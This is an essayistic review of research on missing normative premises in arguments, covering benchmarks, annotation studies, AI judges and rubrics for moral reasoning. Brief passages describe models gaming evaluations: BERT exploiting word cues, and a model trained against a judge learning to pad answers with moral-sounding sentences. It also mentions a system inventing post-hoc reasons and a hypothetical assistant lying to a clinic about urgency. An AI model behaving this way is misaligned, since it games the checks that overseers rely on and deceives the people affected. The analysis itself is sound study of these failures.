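Choosing is easy to score, since each question has one right answer. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) presents a test of this kind, built from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. One reader argued that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws for defence and instinct. To find the missing premise, crowd workers first imagined someone giving the same reason for the opposite claim and wrote down what that person would have to assume, which was that most house cats don't face enemies. Then they changed this as little as possible to suit the original claim, and got "most house cats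 face enemies". A program is given the claim, the reason and both candidate premises, and has to pick the right one. The test has 1,970 items.

Guessing would score 50 per cent, and all but one of the programs in a 2018 competition scored 60 per cent or less. BERT, a language model Google released that year, then reached 77 per cent in its best run, close to the 80 per cent average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because many items depend on facts that nobody had given BERT, such as that Google is a search engine.

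Niven and Kao found that the wording of the candidates gave away many answers. In 64 per cent of the items, only one candidate contained the word "not", and that candidate was correct 61 per cent of the time. Other common words gave similar clues. When they removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the candidates, BERT still reached 71 per cent. They then corrected the test by adding a copy of each item with the opposite claim, so that the previously wrong candidate became correct. Each word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's best run fell to 53 per cent, with an average of 50.

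This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than BERT, but it is a good reason to distrust a high score on the original items. Even with the correction, a program could get an item right without finding any normative premise. For example, "Most house cats face enemies" is a factual claim. Even if it is true, it does not follow that declawing should be illegal unless the law ought to protect a cat's ability to defend itself.

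### Detecting that something is missing

To study enthymeme detection, Pastor and Oostdijk collected 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. At least three annotators independently decided whether each tweet left out a premise, left out a conclusion or contained no enthymeme, and two other people usually reviewed their answers. About a third of the tweets contained an enthymeme, and seven in eight of these lacked a premise rather than a conclusion.

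They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

> α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, alpha was 0.516, excluding 186 tweets that all five annotators labelled. The annotators therefore disagreed about half as often as they would have if the same labels had been assigned at random. If a third of the labels were "enthymeme", for example, two random labels would differ 44 per cent of the time, and an alpha of 0.516 would mean that two annotators disagreed about roughly one tweet in five. Klaus Krippendorff recommended drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.8, and none from data below about 0.67.

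Alpha varied widely between batches of tweets, from 0.32 to 0.76. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this mainly to the annotators, since one group of three scored above 0.7 on both of its batches. But another group of three scored from 0.34 to 0.57, so the tweets or the annotators' tiredness probably mattered too. Most annotators found more than two hours of this work a day excruciating.

Some disagreements between annotators plainly come from errors. While the guidelines were being developed, one annotator gave runs of off-topic answers, often near the end of a set, and did not take part in the final phase. Other disagreements come from differences in interpretation. One tweet mocks the idea that people can "choose" not to be vaccinated and also choose to travel freely. One annotator thought it implied that there was no real choice, because a choice requires two viable options. Two others saw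 no enthymeme, and nothing in the tweet shows who was right.

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute a disagreement between annotators to the difficulty of the task if available information, such as a news story the tweet alludes to, could have settled it. If no such information exists, they consider the disagreement genuine. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, and they describe one tweet, with several overlapping complaints about children's vaccines, that produced both kinds of disagreement.

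Annotators used the label "none" for complete arguments, but also when the missing statement was politically neutral or when they would have had to supply more than one contentious statement. A tweet that omitted two moral premises could therefore count as having no enthymeme.

Pastor and Oostdijk also trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to detect enthymemes. One version learned from the majority's label for each tweet, and the other from probabilities that preserved the annotators' disagreements, so that a disputed tweet might count as 60 per cent likely to contain an enthymeme. On 149 new tweets, the second version found 71 per cent of the enthymemes and the first found 61 per cent. The difference is about five tweets, and the two versions also had different training objectives, so the result is only weak evidence that disagreement is worth preserving. The second version classified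 69 per cent of the tweets correctly, while a program that always answered "none" would have classified 66 per cent correctly.

### Writing the premise and testing it with logic

A language model can easily write a plausible premise, but someone still has to check that it completes the argument. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, try to automate the check. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, reads the stated premise and the claim and writes up to three statements linking them. A parser turns all the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver tests whether the premises entail the claim. A simple example that needs no linking statement shows how the test works:

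1. The premise is "A tiger is walking in the cage", and the claim is "A tiger is moving".
2. The parser splits the premise into two parts: a tiger walks, and the walking is in a cage. The claim has one part: a tiger moves.
3. The program compares the parts using numerical representations of their meaning. "Tiger walks" and "tiger moves" have a similarity of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6, so the program treats them as the same statement, x₁. The part about the cage becomes x₂.
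4. The solver checks whether "x₁ and x₂" could be true while x₁ is false. It could not, so the program reports that the premise entails the claim.

The third step is the weak one because similarity works in both directions. The program would therefore also accept "A tiger is moving, so a tiger is walking". In a moral argument, it might treat "the city may adopt the mandate" as equivalent to "the city ought to adopt the mandate". The formulas also contain only "and" and "not", so the solver cannot draw the usual inferences from a bridging premise that begins with "if".

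On 250 arguments from Habernal's test, the program recognised 28 per cent of the entailments with no added premise, 29 per cent with the crowd workers' premise, and 56 per cent with three statements from the language model. The model may have stated steps that the workers had skipped, or the three extra statements may have given the program more phrases to match with the claim.

To check that the program did not accept everything, Feng and Hunter also had the model write unhelpful statements, which should not lead to the claim. They scored the program with F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that it finds):

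> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With three statements, the program's best F1 for recognising entailment on Habernal's arguments was 0.58. Half the items were entailments, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. The program was a little better at rejecting unhelpful statements, with a best score of 0.72, but it is not yet a reliable check of whether an argument is complete.

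In August 2026 the same researchers extended the method to argument graphs, which show which statements in a text support or attack others. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of a writer who says that landfills produce a lot of odour and are a bad way to handle our trash. Asked for one premise linking the two claims, the model wrote "Odor is a negative environmental impact", an evaluative premise of the kind a critic would look for. Asked for six, it went from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and inadequate waste management. The writer may only have meant that landfills smell horrible, but the longer chain attributes several factual claims to her that she never made and that a critic could easily attack.

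Feng and Hunter tested the program on 420 pairs of statements, split equally among support, attack and no relation. Without added premises it classified 43 per cent correctly, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Adding one premise raised this to 51 per cent, and adding four raised it to about 55 per cent. But they had told the language model beforehand whether each premise supported or attacked the claim. The results therefore show that the model can write a premise to fit a relation it has been given, but they don't show that it can discover the relation itself.

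### Learning from reconstructions

Reconstructed arguments can also serve as training data. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstruct 3,175 arguments, sending each reconstruction back for revision until it passed tests of logical validity and faithfulness to the original. The reconstructions averaged about eight premises, 41 per cent of them unstated in the original. The unstated share was 36 to 38 per cent for arguments written by GPT models and 42 to 52 per cent for the collections written entirely by people. Language models may argue more explicitly than people, but the arguments also differed greatly in length.

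Every reconstruction that Ryu and colleagues sampled was valid, compared with 59 per cent when they simply prompted the same model without extended reasoning. But validity alone is easy to achieve here, because for non-deductive arguments the method allows a bare conditional as a premise, "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which would complete any argument.

Ryu and colleagues then trained two small Qwen models on the reconstructions before training them on seven tasks in legal reasoning, logic and judging arguments. Both models did better on all seven than when trained on the task alone. Legal reasoning improved most, with F1 rising from 0.47 to 0.59 for the smaller model and from 0.55 to 0.63 for the larger. On Habernal's task, the larger model improved only from 91.7 to 92.6 per cent. Ryu and colleagues cite the original version of that task but not Niven and Kao's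 correction, so word clues may account for some of these scores. None of the seven tasks was specifically about moral arguments, so the gains may not carry over to them.

### Reconstructing philosophers' arguments

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested models on moral arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. One language model extracted the arguments and restated their premises and conclusions, then experts reviewed the results and kept about two-thirds. The tested models received a passage with either the premises or the conclusion and had to recover the other part. Another language model judged whether their answers matched the reference version.

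Twelve models had average F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, scoring about 0.08 higher on recovering premises than on recovering conclusions. Kierans and colleagues considered whether models were losing points by refusing to discuss moral theories they disfavored, but one model's written reasoning showed that it attempted the task, so it was losing points for other reasons.

The instructions asked for all the conclusions the premises supported, but the reference version contained only one. A model that listed four conclusions, one of which matched, would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, giving an F1 of 0.4. If it had given only the matching conclusion, it would have scored 1. Models also lost marks for dividing a conclusion in two. One reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. A model that listed deception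 and promise-breaking separately could score zero, because the judge compared each half with the whole conclusion.

Kierans and colleagues therefore varied the instructions for a newer group of five models. Telling the models how many premises to supply had the largest effect. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's score for recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models. Under its best conditions, each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

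Those figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best conditions after seeing the scores. When they gave all five models the same improved instructions, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. The answer format clearly explains part of the low scores, but some of the remaining gap may be real. Nobody has given the same questions to human experts, so it is hard to say how much. The judge is also imperfect. Its agreement with a human rater was only 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does.

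The test may also reward memorization. The models recovered conclusions almost as well without the passage, and often better, probably because their training data included these famous arguments. An unfamiliar argument about one city's vaccine mandate would test reasoning better.

Some of the reference arguments are incomplete. The one about deception relies on the premise that acts with intrinsically bad effects are wrong "in the absence of overriding defeating factors", but its conclusion omits that qualification. Another concludes that cultivating virtues such as prudence is not inherently selfish, because these virtues benefit other people. It needs the further premise that whatever benefits others in this way is not inherently selfish. A model that supplied this premise would lose precision, because the reference version does not contain it. The instructions also called for premises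 "based directly on the text", so the test mostly measures how well models find and paraphrase what a philosopher wrote, and much less whether they can find a moral premise that someone left out.

### Telling facts from values

A program that checks for normative premises also has to recognise them. In 2018, Joonsuk Park and Claire Cardie published a set of 731 public comments on American debt collection rules. Annotators divided the comments into 4,931 statements and sorted them into five types: fact, testimony about personal experience, value, policy and reference to a source. In the vaccine dispute, "The mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year" would be a fact, "Compulsory vaccination is unfair" a value, and "The city should adopt the mandate" a policy. Park and Cardie wanted to know whether each statement had suitable support, such as evidence for a fact or reasons for a policy. The annotators'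 agreement on the types, measured by alpha, was about 0.65.

In 2017 they and Vlad Niculae trained a program on these comments. Its F1 score was about 0.77 for policies and 0.76 for values, but only about 0.41 for facts. Later programs built on pretrained language models have done better overall. The low score for facts still matters because a checker that mistakes a fact for a value will pass an argument that has no normative premise.

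These types do not quite match the distinction between descriptive and normative statements. Under Park and Cardie's scheme, "Debt collectors' letters are confusing" is a value judgement, but it need not be a moral one. "A city may compel vaccination" is normative although it proposes no action, so it fits awkwardly under "policy". A program could reasonably label "The health board is never wrong" as a fact, even when that premise has moral force because the board has opinions about what the city ought to do.

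In 2022, Johannes Kiesel and colleagues tried the more specific task of identifying which human values lie behind an argument. Annotators labelled 5,270 arguments with 54 values, such as being healthy or having freedom of action, and their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.49. The best program's F1 reached 0.81 for one value but averaged only 0.25. In a 2023 competition that used 20 broader categories, the winning program's F1 averaged 0.56. Even a program that identified every value correctly would not recover the bridging premise, because the speaker and the resident both value health and freedom but disagree about whether a city may restrict freedom to protect health.

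Searching for moral words probably misses many normative premises. Pastor and Oostdijk found "is good", "is desirable" or "is important" in 12 per cent of the statements their annotators supplied about immigration, but in only 0.4 per cent of those about COVID-19. Yet mandates and coercion were the most common subject in the COVID-19 group, and another 7 per cent of its statements concerned bodily autonomy. Many of these probably expressed moral objections in other words.

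### Errors that matter most in moral arguments

The most serious error a program can make with moral text is to fill a normative gap with a factual statement. For example, it might complete the vaccine argument with "The vaccine is safe and effective". This statement is relevant and perhaps true, and it makes the argument look finished, but the resident already accepts it. Habernal's test would not penalise this error, because the right answer to an item can itself be factual.

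Confusing "may" with "ought" is nearly as bad. Someone who thinks a city may compel vaccination can still think it unwise, and so has not accepted the speaker's conclusion. Dropping a qualification is similarly bad. If the premise is that lying is wrong unless something more important is at stake, a program that omits the exception attributes to the speaker a view that is much easier to refute. A check based on similarity may well treat the two versions as the same, because they share most of their words.

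When a program only looks for gaps, a missed gap usually matters more than a false alarm. A false alarm makes the speaker waste a minute stating something that everyone accepts, but if the program misses a gap, the resident may never see the premise she would have rejected. F1 can hide this difference because it gives precision and recall equal weight. The better version of DeBERTa missed 29 per cent of the enthymemes, and 46 per cent of the tweets it flagged contained none. A person who reviewed every flagged tweet could correct the false alarms but would never see the missed enthymemes.

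## Checking AI-written moral arguments for normative premises

People now ask AI systems for moral advice. Developers can't judge how well reasoned that advice is by comparing it to a list of correct answers, because people disagree about what belongs on the list. The structure of the reasoning is easier to inspect. For example, a supporter and an opponent of vaccine mandates can agree that an argument for mandates leaves out a normative premise. Checking for such premises therefore looks like a way to assess moral arguments without first settling moral disputes.

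Some evidence supports this hope. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments on the assumption that judging an argument is easier than judging its conclusion. In one case, their raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct, but after discussion they largely agreed about how strong the critique was.

### A procedure and an example

Suppose a father asks an AI system whether he may read his fifteen-year-old daughter's messages without telling her, and it answers:

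> Many parents worry about what their children see online. Surveys suggest that most parents check their teenager's phone, and most people think this is acceptable. It is therefore permissible for you to read your daughter's messages.

A checker could take the answer through six steps:

1. Find the moral conclusion, and note whether it calls something good, permissible or required.
2. List the stated premises.
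3. For each premise, ask whether a change in moral norms could make it false while the other facts stayed the same. If so, it is normative, whatever words it contains.
4. If no premise is normative, record that the argument fails the presence check.
5. Ask whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, write down one or two premises that would complete the argument and that also have consequences for other cases.
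6. Ask whether the person receiving the advice could reasonably reject those premises. If so, ask the system which one it relies on and why.

The conclusion is that the father may read the messages, which is weaker than the claim that he ought to. The premises are that parents worry, that most of them check phones, and that most people think this is acceptable. "Acceptable" is a moral word, but here it only describes what people think. The answer therefore fails the presence check, because the survey results could be the same even if secretly reading a teenager's messages were wrong.

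The premise "Whatever most people accept is permissible" would complete the argument, but it is false, since most people in many societies once accepted slavery. "Parents may secretly read a child's messages when she is in serious danger" is much more plausible, but it makes the surveys irrelevant, and the system would need evidence that the daughter is in danger. A third possible premise is that practices most parents accept are usually harmless, because parents see the results. The surveys would then support the conclusion without proving it, and the daughter could reply that parents who read messages secretly may never learn how their children feel about it.

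As with the vaccine argument, a platitude would be enough to pass the presence check, for example "Parents should care about their children's safety".

### An AI judge's mistake

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers would like a language model to do it. Cooper and colleagues published an example in which Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, made a mistake at the third step above. They asked it to rate a critique of Nelson's argument about Aunt Dahlia, who believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline and whose beliefs are all true. The critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Opus 4 scored it at 0.9.

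Opus 4's written reasoning correctly notes that the premise describes a belief, and calls it "grammatically descriptive". It then claims that the premise "smuggles in normative content", because the belief is about what someone ought to do. But reporting a belief about a duty doesn't assert that the duty exists, and Opus 4 never considers whether the norm comes from the second premise instead. It also calls the supposed error a well-known fallacy, so it may have recognised a familiar objection without testing whether it applied.

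A judge that made this mistake would pass the advice about the daughter's phone. It would count the survey premise as normative because it contains the word "acceptable". This is a serious weakness because appeals to what most people think are among the arguments that most need checking.

A single case does not show how often the model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues chose this one because it was among the model's largest mistakes on their data, but they consider it fairly typical of how models fail, which is by giving a verdict with little reasoning. They found that techniques such as showing a model worked examples first prevented some of these failures.

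### How well models judge arguments

The 2025 dataset contained 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory and politics. To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compared its ratings with an expert's for pairs of critiques of the same position. The penalty is zero if the model ranks the two critiques as the expert did, and the difference between the expert's two scores if it reverses them. Reversing critiques that the expert scored at 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02. But the main rater gave the mistaken critique of Nelson's argument 0 and the correct one 1, so reversing those adds the full penalty of 1.

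Random ratings had an average loss of 0.173 on this measure. Opus 4 averaged 0.099, and GPT-5, the best model tested, averaged 0.080. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference.

The successor to this dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), comes from a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts do not fully agree, the team estimates that the highest achievable score is about 85.

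*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports newer models' ranking error on LMCA data, using the earlier measure. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating, and Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, had an error of 0.100. The data have changed since 2025, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest the best judges have improved considerably.

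The researchers then trained Qwen on the experts' ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, and training made digits close to the expert's score more likely. They divided the data into training and test sets in five ways. The trained model beat the original every time, and closed about half the gap between the original and Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, experts had scored 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or less. The untrained model scored 29 per cent of these at 0.9 or more, and the trained model scored none that high. The untrained model overrated only 10 per cent of 42 equally bad critiques written by people, so it may have scored fluent, confident prose highly even when the reasoning was bad. The gains remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the trained model had not simply memorised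 phrases. It did worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. Longer training improved the results in both languages on the one test set where the researchers tried it.

These results are encouraging, but they don't measure whether a model can tell that a moral argument lacks a normative premise. A model could rate most critiques accurately and still confuse a reported "ought" with an asserted one. Weak critiques in the data are also disproportionately model-written, so a judge can raise its score just by marking down a certain style. The researchers expect a model trained to satisfy such a judge to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the judge only looked for a normative premise, the model could easily pass by adding a sentence about respecting everyone's dignity to every answer.

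### Philosophers' rubrics

Chiu, Lee and colleagues assess moral reasoning more directly in *MoReBench* (2025). They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for marking answers to 1,000 moral dilemmas. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, each describing something a good answer should include or avoid and weighted from −3 to +3. An answer earns credit for every desirable criterion it meets and every fault it avoids. Suppose a rubric had only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3. An answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the fault in the third would earn 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 per cent.

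An AI judge applied the rubrics to the reasoning of 14 models from 2025. The models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. For criteria about weighing considerations and drawing a conclusion from them, the figures for individual models average 48 per cent, although the article's text gives 41.5. The rubrics do not seem to favour particular conclusions. When experts wrote good answers on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas, the average scores for the two sides were 0.53 and 0.55.

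According to the instructions for writing rubrics, a good answer should explain why each consideration is morally relevant, state any assumption it needs, and reach a conclusion that follows from its premises. The instructions do not mention normative premises as such, but an answer that did all this would normally pass both the presence check and the completeness check. Chiu and colleagues also call for clearly separating normative from descriptive considerations, but only in their instructions for writing sample answers.

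The rubric they publish in full is less demanding. In its dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue even though one climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns points for weighing the value of the research against a colleague's well-being, and for explaining how its reasoning justifies its conclusion. But an answer can meet nine of the 20 criteria, worth 22 of the 51 points, without a normative premise by stating only facts or predictions, such as that Alex is the strongest climber or that turning back would put the grant at risk. A complete argument for turning back could also lose points for not mentioning the grant.

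The rubric also does not reward stated principles over judgements about the particular case. Chiu and colleagues told the experts to keep their rubrics neutral between moral theories, and told reviewers to remove criteria that assumed controversial moral claims. In the Himalayan case, an answer loses 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct. A particularist who argued that Alex's safety outweighs the research on this climb could earn full marks.

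### Zhu and Lazar's reply

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underestimate language models. The philosophers had listed every consideration they thought important, while the models had written ordinary answers, which aren't expected to be exhaustive. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, rubrics by three leading models captured 84 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 per cent.

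This comparison is fairer, but the result is less impressive than it seems. Four small models captured 81 to 86 per cent, so the task may be easy or the AI judge lenient. Longer lists also capture more, and in one sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case while the philosophers wrote about 23.

Zhu and Lazar also object that many human-written criteria are too specific. The philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the 11,450 human-written criteria broke this rule. Under one of them, an answer earns credit for describing the bad precedent someone would set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice, which many good answers would leave out. After models rewrote these criteria, the average score rose from 71 to 89 per cent.

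The 44 per cent figure depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three models that Zhu and Lazar compared, and in a sample of the human criteria, all three agreed that a criterion failed in only 24 per cent of cases. After the rewriting, even the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89 per cent, so the new criteria may be too lenient to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre. The rule about generality concerns whether most good answers would mention a point, not whether the point is a general moral principle, so a criterion about what matters to one climber on one mountain can satisfy it.

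One of Zhu and Lazar's findings does bear on missing premises. For each case, they counted the criteria that appeared only in the model's rubric or only in the human one. Across 11 models, 816 of the criteria found only in models' rubrics concerned connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 102 of those found only in human rubrics. Models can evidently identify this connection as something an answer should make, but the counts don't show whether their own answers make it. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that scoring answers against rubrics cannot test whether an answer is logically valid.

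### False passes and false failures

Even a judge who followed the six steps perfectly would pass some bad arguments. If the system advising the father added "Whatever most people accept is permissible", its argument would be valid and rest on a general principle, but a false one. If it added "If most people accept this, you may do it", the argument would be valid, but the father would learn nothing new. Language models can easily produce such sentences. The procedure also doesn't detect invented surveys.

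The presence check would also reject some good arguments. "Your neighbour has collapsed and isn't breathing, so you should call an ambulance" states no normative premise, but nobody needs it stated. Arguments that rely on thick words such as "cruel", or on what people need, may fail if the checker reads those words as purely descriptive. She could count every doubtful word as normative, but she would then pass more arguments that leave out an important premise.

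A defective argument is more usefully defined as one that omits a normative premise its reader could reasonably reject. By this definition, the advice about the daughter's phone is defective, but the advice to call an ambulance is not.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 AI-written moral arguments, of which 10 per cent are defective in this sense. It has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of the defective arguments, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it passes 90 per cent of the others. The results would be:

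| | Defective | Not defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

More than half of the alarms are false, although the judge is right about 89 per cent of the arguments. There are nine times as many acceptable arguments as defective ones, so even a low rate of error on the acceptable ones produces many false alarms. In general:

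> share of alarms that are correct = (d × sensitivity) ÷ (d × sensitivity + (1 − d) × (1 − specificity))

If 40 per cent of the arguments were defective, 320 of 380 alarms would be correct, or 84 per cent. Raising specificity to 98 per cent, with 10 per cent of arguments defective, would have a similar effect, giving 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones. Passing the check is more informative, since only 20 of the 830 arguments that pass are defective, or 2.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the whole set.

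These figures are only illustrative, because none of the studies above measured sensitivity or specificity for missing moral premises. A sensitivity of 80 per cent may be optimistic, since the best program for finding gaps in tweets caught 71 per cent of them.

### Time, agreement and cost

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires human verdicts to compare it with, and these are slow to produce. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a critique of a short position takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. The announcement of their dataset, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, adds that some took more than 30. At 10 minutes each, one expert would need about 167 hours to read all 1,000 arguments. Reading only the 170 flagged arguments would take her about 28 hours, but she would not see the 20 the judge missed.

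Running an AI judge costs very little by comparison. Chiu and colleagues tested several judges on 7,176 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-5 cost $156 and had an F1 of 77 per cent in its worst category. GPT-oss-120b, an open model, cost less than $2 and had an F1 of 76 per cent. A developer could therefore afford to check every answer, and even to run several judges and compare their verdicts.

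Human experts agreed well on these yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. They find it harder to agree on how strong an objection is. When Cooper and colleagues compared ratings of 52 critiques, the raters spent seven or eight hours meeting to discuss their differences. They resolved all but three of the large ones.

In one critique, the critic objects to a proposal that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households, on the grounds that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters scored the strength of this objection at 0.2, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.7. They disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken the objection into account. People who check for missing moral premises will often face this difficulty, because an author who doesn't mention a value may have overlooked it or decided that something else matters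 more.

### What to do with a flagged argument

A developer who rejected every flagged argument in the illustration would discard 90 acceptable arguments to remove 80 defective ones. If she also trained a model on the judge's verdicts, the model might learn to add moral-sounding sentences without giving better reasons.

Using the flags to ask for clarification is much safer. A false alarm wastes only a moment of the reader's time, and a correct flag may reveal a premise he would reject. If the father asks why it matters what most people think, the system may reply that parents may read messages to protect a child from danger, and he can notice that he has no evidence of danger. The system may have made up this reason after giving its advice, so a developer should not treat it as a record of how the system reached its conclusion, but that matters less to the father, who mainly needs a reason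 he can assess.

The question should say why someone might reject the missing premise. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, a critique that merely calls a plausible claim unjustified gets little credit, while one that argues the claim is false usually gets much more. For the advice about the phone, "Most people have accepted practices that were wrong, so why trust them about this one?" is a stronger criticism than "You have not stated a normative premise."

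The procedure can also help people locate a disagreement. Suppose the daughter gets an argument from a second system that her father may not read her messages. His argument relies on the premise that parents may monitor a child's conversations to prevent possible harm, and hers on the premise that a fifteen-year-old has a right to private conversations unless there is evidence of danger. Father and daughter can now see that they agree he could read the messages if a stranger had threatened her, but disagree about whether he may read them just as a precaution. False alarms hardly matter in this use, because the aim isn't to sort good arguments from bad, and each side only has to accept the wording of its own premise.

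### Learning values from observation

Developers can make the same mistake as the system that advised the father. Value alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on appropriate values, and one approach is to have a system learn values from what people do, say or prefer. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) that people's approval of a kind of act does not imply that an AI system ought to perform it. The developer also needs the premise that the system ought to follow the values it observes, which is doubtful if the people it observes are prejudiced or cruel. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson call leaving out this premise a naturalistic fallacy, using Moore's phrase for the step from "is" to "ought".

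They propose that developers take ethical principles from moral reasoning and use observation to apply them. One of their principles is, roughly, that a person should act on a reason only if the act would still achieve its purpose when everyone with the same reason did the same. Suppose an AI assistant plans to tell a clinic that its user's case is urgent, just to get him an earlier appointment. Observation can help predict whether clinics would still believe such claims if every assistant made them. Clinics probably would not, so the plan fails the test.

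Defenders of learning from observation can reply that they do have a normative premise. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. The claim that machines should satisfy human preferences is normative, and observation only helps to apply it. This answers the charge of fallacy, but critics can still attack the premise, for instance because some people's preferences are sadistic.

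A developer might also reply that people's moral judgements are evidence of what is right, even though they do not make it right. This requires the premise that people judge such matters reliably, which is a weaker version of the claim that Aunt Dahlia is always right and is more plausible about some subjects than others. Or the developer might say that she has no right to impose her own principles on millions of users. This is a premise about legitimate authority, and it counts against Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's proposal too, since many users would reject their principles.

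The researchers who trained Qwen on expert ratings also rely on a normative premise. The fact that experts scored a critique at 0 does not entail that a model ought to do the same. The researchers assume that these experts judge arguments well enough for a model to imitate them. This assumption is easy to accept for the critique of Nelson's argument, because the experts can explain what is wrong with it and anyone can check their explanation, but harder to accept for the objection to relocating households, which the experts still disagreed about after hours of discussion.
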